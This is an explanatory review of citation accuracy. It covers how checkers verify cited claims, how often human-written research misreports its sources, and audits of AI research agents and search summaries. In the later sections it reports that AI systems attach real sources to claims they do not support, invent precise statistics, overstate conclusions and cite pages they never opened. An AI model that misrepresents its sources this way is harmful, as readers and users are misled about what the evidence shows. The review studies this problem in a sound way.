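"In older adults, a 12-week walking programme lowered systolic blood pressure by 8 mmHg and worked as well as medication, and most participants were still walking six months later [14]."

The checker splits the sentence into three claims, about blood pressure, medication and what participants did later. "In older adults" applies to all three. The only citation comes at the end, and all three claims seem to describe the same trial, so the checker treats the citation as covering the whole sentence.

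Reference 14 turns out to be the right paper, a trial with 60 people in the walking group and 60 in a comparison group. Its abstract reports that blood pressure fell by 8 mmHg in the walking group, and mentions neither medication nor the six-month follow-up. A checker who stopped there would pass the first claim and reject the other two. The full text leads to different verdicts:

| Claim | What the full text contains | Verdict |
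|---|---|---|
| The programme lowered systolic blood pressure by 8 mmHg | A fall of 8 mmHg in the walking group and 3 mmHg in the comparison group; all participants had untreated high blood pressure | Partly supported |
| It worked as well as medication | No group took medication; the discussion compares the result with earlier drug trials | Not found |
| Most participants were still walking six months later | 34 of the 60 walkers, in a table | Supported |

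The number in the first claim is correct, but its interpretation is wrong. Blood pressure fell by 3 mmHg even in people who did not join the programme, so the programme accounts for a fall of about 5 mmHg. The claim also leaves out that everyone in the trial had high blood pressure.

The medication claim is the most serious problem. The trial never compared walking with medication. Its discussion section mentions drugs, which a hurried checker might accept as support, but the passage only cites other studies. The checker records "not found" and notes those studies, since one of them might contain a proper comparison.

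A single verdict for the whole sentence would depend on the rule used. *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications* records the most serious error when there are several, so the sentence would fail because of the medication claim. Under Gazendam and colleagues' rule, the verdict would depend on the purpose of the citation. The sentence would fail in an article about whether patients can replace their tablets with walking, but it might count as partly substantiated in one about whether people stick to exercise programmes. Three separate verdicts avoid this problem and show the writer what to fix. An accurate version would be: "In older adults with untreated high blood pressure, a 12-week walking programme lowered systolic pressure by about 5 mmHg more than no programme, and 34 of 60 participants were still walking six months later."

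### How far trained raters agree

Two careful people can follow these steps and still reach different verdicts. Researchers usually measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Suppose two raters check 100 citations, each calls 80 of them supported and 20 unsupported, and they agree on 90. If they had assigned those verdicts at random, they would have agreed on about 68 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69.

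Real studies get similar results. Baethge and Jergas found seven that reported kappa, with an average of 0.73 and a range from 0.61 to 0.96, which they describe as good agreement. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* reports simple percentage agreement of 83% to 90% in the studies that give it.

The 0.96 at the top of the range comes from Gazendam and colleagues, but they seem to have calculated it from only the first 20 citations, which is a small sample. The figure is also slightly odd, because a single disagreement among 20 citations would lower an ordinary kappa to 0.95 or less. They may have used a weighted kappa or included more citations than the paper suggests.

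Raters agree less about minor errors. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* found only one study that calculated kappa separately for them, which reported a kappa of 0.26. This may be partly because kappa tends to be low for rare verdicts. If two raters each call 8 of 100 citations minor errors and agree on 90 of the 100, kappa is only 0.32. But minor errors are also harder to judge, because raters have to decide how much a wrong detail matters.

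*Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications* measured how well the students agreed at each step. They agreed almost perfectly on which sentences a citation covered (0.96), mainly because it was usually only the sentence containing the citation. They agreed much less on which sentences in the source were relevant (0.37) and on the verdict (0.31). These two scores come from the second round, after the students had discussed their disagreements. In the first round, they were 0.20 and 0.18.

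Disagreement about which sentences are relevant is not always serious, since a paper may state the same finding in several places. Disagreement about the verdicts is more worrying, but the students had to choose among eight, and some were similar. A claim that one student thought oversimplified the source might seem unsubstantiated to another. The students were also not specialists in the papers' topics, whereas the medical studies mostly relied on experts in the field. The 0.31 is therefore not directly comparable with the average of 0.73, though it suggests that judgments about the type of error are less dependable than judgments about whether a source supports a claim.

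Baethge and Jergas recommend that two people judge each citation independently, and many of the medical studies settled disagreements by discussion. Outside research, usually only one person checks, so keeping the passage next to each verdict matters even more, because a second person can look at a doubtful case without repeating the search.

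## How often human-written research misreports its sources

About one in six quotations in medical publications fails a check of whether the source supports it. This estimate comes from a 2025 meta-analysis by Baethge and Jergas, covering 46 studies in which researchers checked citations in medical publications against their sources and counted the errors. The studies cover 32,074 quotations or references, 14 countries and 22 medical fields. The newest citations date from 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, so the results describe people writing with little or no help from AI.

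| Type of error | Studies | Average rate | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 46 | 16.9% | 14.1–20.0% | 5–46% |
| Major | 36 | 8.0% | 6.4–10.0% | 2–26% |
| Minor | 36 | 7.8% | 5.7–10.5% | 1–38% |
| Secondary quotations | 18 | 5.3% | 3.3–8.5% | 1–36% |

The last three rows add up to more than the first because each row is based on a different set of studies. For example, only 18 studies reported secondary quotations.

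The confidence interval shows that the average is estimated fairly precisely. The prediction interval shows where a new study's result would probably fall, so it is more useful for judging a particular journal. For all errors, it runs from 5% to 46%, so the average is a poor guide to any one journal.

Baethge and Jergas found little that predicts where errors occur. Journals with a higher impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite their recent articles, had slightly fewer errors (a correlation of −0.25, p = 0.043). They write that impact factor explains 7.5% of the variation, although squaring the correlation gives 6.4%. Both figures are too small to make a journal's prestige a good reason to skip the check. Surgical and non-surgical fields had similar total error rates, and 14 of the 16 studies that looked for a link with the number of references found none.

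The estimate mostly describes original research articles, since few of the studies looked at reviews or editorials. It also leaves out claims that needed a citation but had none.

### Why earlier reviews gave other figures

Ten years earlier, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, by the same two researchers, put the error rate at 25.4%. In 2017, Scott Mogull's *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* put it at 14.5%. The estimates differ because the reviews counted differently, mostly in what they divided the errors by, not because medical writers became more careful.

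Suppose an article lists 100 references and cites some of them more than once, so its text contains 156 quotations. If 25 of those quotations are wrong, the article has 25 errors per 100 references, but only 16% of its quotations are wrong. This example uses the average ratio that Baethge and Jergas calculated from 14 studies, 1.56 quotations per reference.

Many of the original studies divided the number of errors by the number of references and reported the result as a percentage. Mogull objected that this is misleading because a reference can be quoted more than once, and mentioned an extreme case of one reference with 13 quotations. The 15 studies in Mogull's main analysis recorded 804 errors for 3,337 references, or 24.1 errors per 100 references. Using a ratio of 1.66 quotations per reference, Mogull estimated that there were about 5,535 quotations, which gives an error rate of 14.5%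 per quotation.

Baethge and Jergas found in 2025 that an average of 16.9% of citations misreported their sources, down from 25.4% in their 2015 review. But when they applied their 2025 method to the 28 studies from the 2015 review, the rate for those studies was 17.0%, so the drop is not evidence that citations have become more accurate.

This method requires the number of quotations each study covered, which Baethge and Jergas had to estimate (impute) for the 22 of 46 studies that did not report it. Those 22 studies had an average error rate of 12.7%, compared with 21.5% for the other 24. The adjustment seems to account for most of the difference, because multiplying 12.7% by 1.56 to undo it gives about 20%.

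The adjustment probably lowers the error rate too much in some cases. One study in Mogull's review took 200 references from eye journals and reported a verdict only on the first quotation of each. Fifty of those quotations (25%) were wrong. Mogull divided the 50 errors by an estimated 332 quotations and got 15.1%, although the study had reported no verdict on the other 132. Four other studies recorded only the worst error for each reference, so the adjusted rate includes all the quotations but not all the errors. Mogull suggests that these selection rules may have made the final estimate slightly too high, but leaving out errors this way would tend to make it too low.

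For the medical journals in these studies, 16.9% is therefore a cautious estimate, and the true average could well be nearer 20%. Baethge and Jergas also think they are more likely to have underestimated the rate than overestimated it. Small studies with unwelcome results sometimes go unpublished, and when Baethge and Jergas tried to correct for this, their estimate rose to 18.7%.

The reviews also treated secondary quotations differently. Removing them from the 2015 estimate, where the data allowed, lowered it from 25.4% to 21.5%. Mogull kept them out of the main rate and reported them separately. In the seven studies that gave both figures, 17.0% of quotations misreported the source's content and 10.4% were secondary. Counting both as errors could give a rate of up to 27% for the same articles.

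These denominators are easy to confuse. *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications*, itself a study of quotation errors, cites the 2015 review as finding a quotation error in 25.4% of medical articles, but the review's figure was 25.4% of references. By the review's estimate, an average article with 50 references has about six that are completely wrong, so an article without any errors would be unusual.

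### Whether citations have improved

The first of these studies appeared in 1985, so authors and editors have had plenty of time to respond. Baethge and Jergas compared each study's error rate with the year of the citations it examined and found almost no trend (slope −0.002 per year, 95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.02, p = 0.85). Major errors, minor errors and secondary quotations showed no clear trend either.

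The slope is the yearly change in the logarithm of the odds of an error. At −0.03 per year, a rate of 17% would fall to about 13% in ten years, and at 0.02 it would rise to about 20%. The data therefore rule out a rapid change but not a slow one, which could add up to a large change over four decades. Baethge and Jergas describe the rate as constant, but "no sign of improvement" would be safer. The comparison is also indirect, because the older and newer studies covered different journals.

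Secondary quotation, one kind of citation error, may have become more common in polar research. *How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?* (Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield, 2025) describes a study of the field in which secondary quotations made up 9.2% of citations in articles from 2018 and 2019. The rate was 2.6% in a sample from 1980 to 2019.

A reference manager copies the authors, title and page numbers from a database, and a DOI makes them easy to look up. Neither checks whether a paper supports the sentence that cites it, so it would make sense if bibliographic errors had fallen but quotation errors had not.

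Direct evidence that reference errors have become less common is hard to find. *The Accuracy of Reference Lists in Five Experimental Psychology Journals* found author errors, most often wrong initials, in 12% of references from 1999. A recent count in the same five journals would show whether this has improved, but the newer studies measure other things. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) compared conference papers from 2021 and 2025 but ignored misspelled words and small omissions, which are the errors a reference manager ought to prevent. It found 38 references, in 13 of 353 papers, that led nowhere or to an unrelated paper, and these look more like fabrications than accidental errors.

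Software also makes bibliographic errors. Scheinfeld and Chung (2024), in *MEDLINE citation tool accuracy*, tested the buttons that generate references in PubMed and Ovid MEDLINE, two services for searching the medical literature. None of the 60 references they generated, 30 from each service, was completely correct. Complete correctness is a demanding standard, but the result means writers still have to check the references the software gives them. The safest conclusion is that quotation errors persisted while DOIs and reference managers spread. It remains unproven whether bibliographic errors fell over the same period.

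### Rates outside medicine

Researchers have found similar rates in other fields. Smith and Cumberledge (2020), in *Quotation Errors in General Science Journals*, checked 250 random citations and found errors in 25%. The citations came in equal numbers from *Science*, *Science Advances*, *Nature*, *Nature Communications* and *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, according to Times Higher Education's *Quarter of citations in top journals ‘wrong or misleading’*. About half of the faulty citations, 12.9% of the whole sample, were impossible to substantiate.

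With only 250 citations, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way. The rate in these journals could therefore be 20%, close to the medical average. It is unlikely to be much lower, even though these journals are among the most prestigious in science.

The 2015 review speculated that medicine's bare reference lists contribute to the errors by making it easy to get away with a misleading citation, whereas scholars in the humanities often discuss their sources in footnotes. It noted that no known study had tested this. Cumberledge and colleagues have since examined leading history journals, and The College Fix reported their result under the headline *1 in 4 citations in leading history journals are inaccurate*. Footnotes may still help a little, but they clearly don't solve the problem.

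Education research did somewhat better. Radboud University's *Educational researchers quite good at citing each other* reports that Ard Lazonder and Noortje Janssen analysed 500 articles from 244 journals and judged 85% of references correct. Half of the errors were minor. A journal's impact factor made no difference. Authors who misreported their own earlier work made less serious errors than those who misreported other people's.

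The 2015 review describes an ecology study of 306 references in which 7.2% did not support the statement, 11.1% were ambiguous and 5.6% were secondary quotations. The error rate is between 7% and 24%, depending on which of these count as errors. Wakeling and colleagues give the total error rate of a marine ecology study as 13.6%, but the study's title puts the share of inappropriate citations at one in four, presumably because that figure includes ambiguous citations.

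The Association for Psychological Science's *Cite the Good Cite* quotes an estimate that one in ten psychology citations completely mischaracterises the cited study's findings. This is close to the 8.0% rate of major citation errors in medicine.

A few results are much higher. *Cognitive biases and research miscitations* (2025) reports miscitation in 44.8% of cases, based on a systematic review of more than 1,400 papers. It suggests that even careful authors may mix up two sources, remember the gist of a paper without its details, or believe a claim because they have seen it often. These explanations are plausible, and the review found some support for them.

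*Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications* also reports a high error rate, 39.2% of 3,063 citations. About a third of those errors are the unclear citations described earlier. Without them, the rate is 25.6%, about the same as in the general science journals.

Some studies follow citations to a single paper instead of sampling a journal or a field, and the misquotation rates they report range from 7.8% to 98%. The highest rate is for a commentary that criticised the Newcastle-Ottawa scale, a tool for judging the quality of medical studies. Almost every author who cited the commentary indirectly presented it as support for using the scale. Baethge and Jergas leave such studies out of their average, since researchers may choose a paper because they have noticed people misquoting it.

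### Whether the assessors were too strict

The rates above may overstate the problem, because people who set out to count errors may be harsher than ordinary readers. Every citation simplifies its source to some extent, and an assessor could count ordinary simplification as an error.

Wakeling and colleagues asked researchers whether other papers had cited their work appropriately. They collected citations from open-access articles published between 2018 and 2020, removed self-citations, and emailed 127,928 researchers a paragraph that cited their work. Of the 2,648 who replied, 16.6% disagreed that the citation was appropriate, almost the same as the 16.9% in the medical meta-analysis. Rates varied between disciplines from 13.1% to 20.4%, a spread that could be due to chance (p = 0.185).

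About a quarter of the cited authors thought the citation oversimplified their article, but 43.7% of those still called it appropriate. One wrote that there was more nuance than the statement suggested, "but it's good enough".

The survey also asked how far the article supported the statement, and those answers show how much the error rate depends on the standard:

| What counts as an error | Share of citations |
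|---|---|
| The cited article contradicts the statement or is unrelated to it | 8.1% |
| The cited author does not consider the citation appropriate | 16.6% |
| The cited article does not fully support the statement | 37.6% |

Most of the rates in this section fall within this range. The rate of clear failures, 8.1%, is very close to the 8.0% rate of major errors that Baethge and Jergas found using a quite different method. Stricter judging therefore seems to raise the total error rate a good deal but the rate of the worst errors much less.

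Only about 2% of the researchers replied, which is a real weakness. Wakeling and colleagues blame spam filters, which would bias the results less than if annoyed authors had been more likely to reply. Cited authors are not neutral judges either. They know their work well and may resent a careless summary, but they also benefit from being cited.

In another study that Wakeling and colleagues also describe, researchers checked 7,438 citations to 27 papers by members of their own team and found errors in only 9.2%. They consulted a cited paper's first author only when the initial review suggested an error, so this step could remove errors from the count but not add any that the reviewers had missed. That may partly explain the low rate.

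Two studies of orthopaedic journals found errors in 34.2% and 17.9% of quotations, according to Mogull's recalculated figures. Their rates were close for the two journals that both studies covered: 22.8% and 20.0% for the American edition of the *Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*, and 15.8% and 16.2% for the British edition. The difference in the totals may therefore come mostly from the other journals rather than from stricter assessors.

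Studies with better methods did not find lower error rates. In the 2015 review, studies that picked references at random and used at least two independent raters found a higher error rate (29.9%) than the rest (21.5%), although this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.189). The 2025 meta-analysis found no link between a study's quality and the error rate it reported.

Some errors leave little room for judgement. *Quotation Accuracy of Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Protocols on Acupuncture* (Morán, Romero-Moreno and colleagues, 2021) examined citations of protocols, which are plans that researchers publish before carrying out a review and which therefore contain no results. One article cited a protocol as "a recent meta-analysis" that had shown acupuncture to help with knee arthritis, and another credited a protocol with exact percentages.

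Morán and colleagues counted 38 wrong citations and give the rate as 31.4% of 121. That total is inconsistent with their other counts. They also report 109 correct citations and 18 that they could not verify, which makes 165 in all, and the rate would then be 23%. Of the 38 errors, 37 treated a study plan as a finished study, which is not a harmless simplification.

### How much the errors matter

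A wrong citation for a passing remark does less damage than one for the main argument. In 2020 Baethge rated how important wrong quotations in psychiatry papers were to the message of the paper that contained them. According to Baethge and Jergas's summary, 21% were highly important, 74% were of intermediate importance and 5% were negligible.

If those shares held throughout medicine, about 3.5% of all quotations would be both wrong and highly important. An article with 50 references would have about 78 quotations, of which 13 would be wrong, including about three highly important ones. This calculation is rough, and the errors in Baethge's study may not be typical, since Wakeling and colleagues give its error rate as 40%, the highest of the studies they compared.

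The survey of cited authors suggests that errors are somewhat more common in less important citations. Authors approved of 68.9% of citations that provided general background, compared with 75.9% of those for a method, a tool or data. The gap was wider between citations of a central element of the cited article (83.2% approved) and citations of a minor element (52.8%).

Many authors who notice errors seem to find them tolerable, or at least not worth contesting. In the same survey, 57% of respondents had seen an inappropriate citation of their work, but only 11.3% had ever done anything about it, usually by writing to the citing authors. Some pointed out that researchers have little reason to object, since even a bad citation improves their citation statistics. Others had asked for corrections without success.

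A wrong citation does not make the rest of a paper wrong. A trial's measurements are the same whether or not its introduction describes earlier trials correctly. The 2015 review considers the possibility that careful citation contributes little to scientific progress, which may depend more on ingenuity and persistence. But it notes that doctors who spend their time with patients are less used than researchers to reading papers sceptically, and are more likely to take a citation as proof.

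Baethge and Jergas acknowledge that there is little firm evidence that inaccurate citations cause harm. *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications* mentions the best-known possible case, an analysis suggesting that inaccurate citations of a 1980 letter may have contributed to the opioid epidemic in the United States. It is much harder to show what doctors would have prescribed without those citations than to show that the citations were wrong.

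Errors can also reach people who have no practical way to check them. The American Psychological Association sends courts briefs about relevant research. *Why citation accuracy matters in psychological science* (2025) discusses a study by Marcus and colleagues, who found that 7% of the citations in these briefs completely misrepresented the research and another 20% left out key qualifiers. Those omissions could matter a great deal to a judge deciding whether a finding applies to a case, but the figures do not show whether the omissions changed any court's decision.

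## How often AI-written answers and reports cite real sources that do not support them

AI-written answers usually link to real pages, but many of those pages do not fully support the sentences that cite them. Estimates of the failure rate range from about one in ten to three in four, partly because the systems and the auditors' counting methods differ. Two audits from 2026 are especially useful because they tested the same citations for both whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim.

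### Working links that fail a fact check

Onweller and colleagues gave 14 models a web search tool and research questions from two public test sets, DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp. The models wrote reports with links in the text. A program split each report into sentences, matched the links to the sentences and fetched the linked pages. Each pair of sentence and page then went through the three steps described earlier, which test the link, the topic and the facts.

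| Model | Working links | Page on topic | Passed the fact check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
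| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Twelve of the 14 models had more than 94% working links, while the share of citations that passed the fact check ranged from 24% to 77%. GPT-5.4 and Pixtral Large both had 100% working links but failed about half of the fact checks. Checking that a linked page is on the right topic is not much more help than checking that the link works, since 94% of GPT-5.4's links led to pages on the right subject.

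The open-weight models Pixtral Large, Llama 4 Maverick and OSS-120B produced valid cited reports for only 17% to 40% of the questions, so their scores are based on few reports.

### What may inflate the failures

A claim can fail the fact check even if the source does not contradict it. The model judge gave a 1 if the page supported the facts or was consistent with them, and a 0 if the page contradicted them, did not mention them or left the matter uncertain. It had no score for partial support, so a sentence could fail because the page lacked one of its five details. GPT-5.4's 52% failure rate therefore includes irrelevant pages, small errors and uncertain cases in unknown proportions.

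The judge may also have missed evidence further down the page. For the topic check, it received only the page's first 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words. Onweller and colleagues state this limit only for that check, but if the fact check used the same shortened text, any claim from later in a long article would have counted as absent.

The rule for pairing links with sentences is another possible cause. If a model wrote four sentences and put a link after the last one, the program tested all four against the linked page. If the first was the model's own general remark, the page probably didn't contain it, and the citation failed even if the page supported the last sentence.

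Several links on one sentence cause the opposite problem. The judge compared each page separately with the whole sentence, so two pages that together support it could both fail. Both would have passed under Gazendam and colleagues' rule for grouped citations in orthopaedic papers.

The sample also seems smaller than the 130 questions the paper reports. The shares of questions that produced a valid report (16.7%, 83.3%, 96.7% and so on) are all multiples of one-thirtieth, which is possible with 30 questions per model but not with 130. There are many more citations, with 1,272 attributions for GPT-5 Mini alone, but citations in the same report tend to share the same problems. Gaps of a few points between models may therefore be due to chance.

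The scoring and pairing rules, and any shortening of the text, would all increase the number of citations counted as unsupported, so the true rate is probably lower than the table suggests. The judge's mistakes could raise or lower the measured rate. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), an automatic scorer at first accepted only 32 of 100 cited claims, while two human annotators accepted 78 and 82. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), the model judge was more lenient than the researchers in 85% of their disagreements.

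### More searching, fewer supported claims

Onweller and colleagues also varied how much two of the models could search, capping tool calls (requests to use a tool such as web search) at seven levels from 2 to 150.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, passed the fact check | Claude Opus 4.6, passed the fact check |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
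| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The scores for working links and relevant pages stayed above 92% throughout. The reported average fall in accuracy of "approximately 42%" is in percentage points (61.9 for GPT-5.4 and 22.1 for Opus 4.6). GPT-5.4 lost 79% of its initial accuracy score and Opus 4.6 lost 28%.

The first scores are uncertain because they may come from very few citations. Opus 4.6's 80.0% at two tool calls could be 4 out of 5, and GPT-5.4's 78.6% could be 11 out of 14. If Opus 4.6 had only five citations, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 38% to 96%, and most of its decline could be chance. GPT-5.4's decline is harder to attribute to chance. Its last score, 16.7%, seems to come from at least 120 citations, and even if its first score came from only 14, the 95% interval would start at about 52%, far above 16.7%.

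Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, because a model that has read more pages has more facts to mix up. That is plausible, but the reports probably also changed as the model searched more. A model can make only a few simple claims after two searches, and it is likely to make more specific ones after a long investigation. Longer reports may also have more uncited sentences before each link, which would count as failures under the pairing rule. The experiment did not separate these explanations.

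Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, provide some support for the overload explanation. They examined three deep research systems in which several AI components pass notes to one another. Components that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of the sentences sampled. A component that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62.0%.

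But *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026), which studied newer models, found no such pattern within individual systems when it measured how far reports overstate their evidence. Although systems that cited more documents tended to overstate more, any one system's reports with more documents were no worse than its reports with fewer (a correlation of 0.03). The study measured the strength of conclusions, not the accuracy of individual citations, so both results can be right. The evidence for an effect of search depth is therefore fairly convincing for GPT-5.4, but the effect is unproven as a general rule.

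### Real papers attached to the wrong claims

The vaccine example at the start comes from the other audit. Jeong gave three models (DeepSeek-V4, Qwen3.6 and GLM-5.1) unsettled biomedical questions and ten tools for searching medical databases. Of the 4,863 citations in their answers, only 0.7% were fabricated. GLM-5.1, acting as judge, then compared the real citations with the claims attached to them. Claude Opus 4.7, from a different company, repeated the comparison.

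| Model | Real citations | Fully supported | Partly supported | Unsupported | Unsupported, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 41.2% | 45.8% | 13.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 29.8% | 49.9% | 20.2% | 13.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 4.1% | 39.2% | 56.7% | 64.9% |
| All three | 4,649 | 37.4% | 46.7% | 15.9% | 10.6% |

The first judge counted about 740 real citations that did not support their claims and about 35 fabricated ones. A reviewer who checked only whether each source existed would have caught fewer than one in 20 of these bad citations.

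The overall rate mostly reflects DeepSeek-V4, which supplied 72% of the citations. If each model counted equally, the unsupported share would be about 30%, but that would give far too much weight to GLM-5.1's 97 citations.

The share of fully supported citations is much less certain than the share of unsupported ones, because the two judges applied very different standards for full support. Claude Opus 4.7 rated 28.1% of the citations partly supported, which leaves about 61% fully supported, while GLM-5.1 rated 37.4% fully supported. Both judges ranked DeepSeek-V4 best and GLM-5.1 worst among the models tested.

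Both judges read only titles and abstracts, so they could have missed support in the full text. When Jeong had 149 citations judged again on the full text, 16.1% were unsupported, so relying on abstracts seems to have mattered little. But the judges were stricter than a human reader without medical training. Of 50 citations chosen to include many doubtful ones, the reader called 6 unsupported, GLM-5.1 called 18 and Claude Opus 4.7 called 11. The judges may have been too harsh, or the reader may have accepted papers because they were on the right topic, and only specialists could settle which.

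Among 879 answers with audited citations, those with an unsupported citation did about as well as the others on a separate test of whether they cited real evidence (risk ratio 1.07, 95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.31). Many of them cited a good source as well as a bad one, so readers can't tell from the quality of the rest of an answer whether a particular citation supports its claim.

The worst results came from reference answers that a language model had written for some of the questions. Nearly all the PubMed records they cited existed, but about 74% of roughly 360 citations did not support their claims, and the second judge found nearly the same rate. Jeong therefore did not grade other models against these answers. Anyone who uses AI-written answers as an answer key should check the citations first, because a model could otherwise score well by repeating a wrong source.

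### Earlier results

*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises SourceCheckup, an evaluation of older models that Wu and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in 2025. Wu and colleagues asked seven models medical questions and found that 50% to 90% of the responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported.

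Magesh and colleagues tested commercial legal research tools in 2024 and found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of responses. Their definition includes answers that are wrong about the law, so this is not a rate of unsupported citations. The companies have since replaced the models several times, so these results describe older versions of the tools.

Wiki Education, which trains new Wikipedia editors, used a detection program that flagged 178 of the 3,078 new articles from its courses as probably AI-written. About half its staff then spent a month of summer 2025 checking them. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that only 7% of the flagged articles had fake sources, but more than two-thirds contained claims missing from the sources cited. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this problem.

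The staff did not check a similar set of human-written articles, so the failure rate for those is unknown. The people who pasted in the text may also have used chatbots without web search. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), a follow-up from July, still describes such claims as frequent but gives no new rate. In March, English Wikipedia had banned adding chatbot text.

### Newer systems

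Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, probably reach more people than any research agent. Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, analysed 1,609 of them at the request of the *New York Times*. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports that 91% gave the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by their sources. Of the individual claims in the overviews, 67% were supported.

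The rate per answer looks worse than the rate per claim because one unsupported claim fails the whole answer. The overviews contained about three claims each. If each claim independently had a 67% chance of being supported, only 30% of the overviews would be fully supported.

Oumi's judge saw only the passage that Google had highlighted on each page, so support elsewhere on the page counted as missing. Google also objected that the test questions, from a set called SimpleQA, are not typical searches and that some of the official answers are wrong. Errors in those answers would affect the accuracy figure more than the support figure, which uses them only to decide which overviews were correct.

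Answers can also become more accurate while their sources support them less often. Oumi ran 158 questions both before and after Google changed the underlying model from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The share of answers that were correct rose from 89% to 94%, but the share that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. Among correct answers, the share without full support rose from about 42% to about 60%. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports this rise as 37% to 56% "of correct answers", but those figures are shares of all 158 answers.

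Hirsch and colleagues examined three deep research systems, which appeared at first to do worse. Citation recall, the share of sentences needing a citation that are supported by their cited sources, was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. The audit used the pages that each system had saved while working, so dead links and paywalls cannot explain the failures.

Recall also counts sentences with no citation as failures. Only about 11% of MS-Agent's errors were claims without support in what the responsible component had read. Most of the rest were missing or incomplete citations, and some pointed to the system's internal notes instead of a source. Combined with its recall, this suggests that very roughly 8% of the sentences that needed a citation had no basis. The same calculation gives about 13% for AI-Q. Unsupported claims do explain the poor score of TrajectoryKit,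 which runs on a much smaller model. They made up 95% of its errors, and the system often invented a precise statistic and attached it to a real source.

Even when every sentence has a supporting source, a report's conclusion can be stronger than the evidence as a whole justifies. Singha Roy and colleagues call this smoothing. They extracted the main conclusions from each report, searched all the cited documents for evidence for and against each conclusion, and had a model judge score the mismatch from 1 (none) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). A score of 3 or more means the conclusion is materially misleading. The ranges below are for four sets of questions.

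| System | Conclusions scored 3 or more |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% |

These rates may be too high, since one human annotator gave a score of 3 or more to only 62% of the claims that the judge had scored that high. The study also found that one reason newer models still misreport sources is that they often don't open them. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on what the search tool returned, which for Luna was mostly short extracts with a median length of 585 characters.

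Giving the models the full documents helped only a little. Combining the documents with instructions to match the strength of each claim to the evidence helped more, cutting the share of materially misleading conclusions from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5.

### How much the pass mark matters

The same output can look excellent or poor depending on what counts as support. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes. They gave the models relevant sections of clinical guidelines and told them to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. A model judge then decided whether each quotation alone supported its claim.

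Claude Opus 5's quotations fully supported 37.1% of its claims and at least partly supported 97.7%. When Zhang and colleagues searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%. Most of the claims that the original quotations did not fully support were therefore supported by the text the model had been given, but the model had quoted too little of it.

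GPT-5.4 fully supported 75.6% of its claims in this test, but passed fewer than half of the fact checks in Onweller and colleagues' audit. The guideline task was easier in one way, because someone else had already found the right documents. A model's score in one audit is therefore a poor predictor of its score in another.

Some published figures are not estimates of real-world error. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) uses a test in which only 18.4% of citations have factual support, a share deliberately kept low to make the test hard for model judges.

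### Whether AI does worse than human authors

Baethge and Jergas found errors in an average of 16.9% of quotations in medical articles, which is lower than most of the AI rates above. But the usual comparison with a fact-check failure rate of 50% is unfair. Medical researchers generally accept a claim if the source supports it somewhere in the full text. A judge that fails every absent or uncertain detail would find more errors in human writing too.

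Rates per answer are even less comparable. Research has found that 50% to 90% of AI responses are not fully supported, but almost every medical article would fail the same test because one wrong citation is enough to fail.

The fairest comparison is between Jeong's audit and the survey by Wakeling and colleagues, which asked researchers whether other papers had cited their work accurately. Both have separate categories for citations with no support and those with incomplete support.

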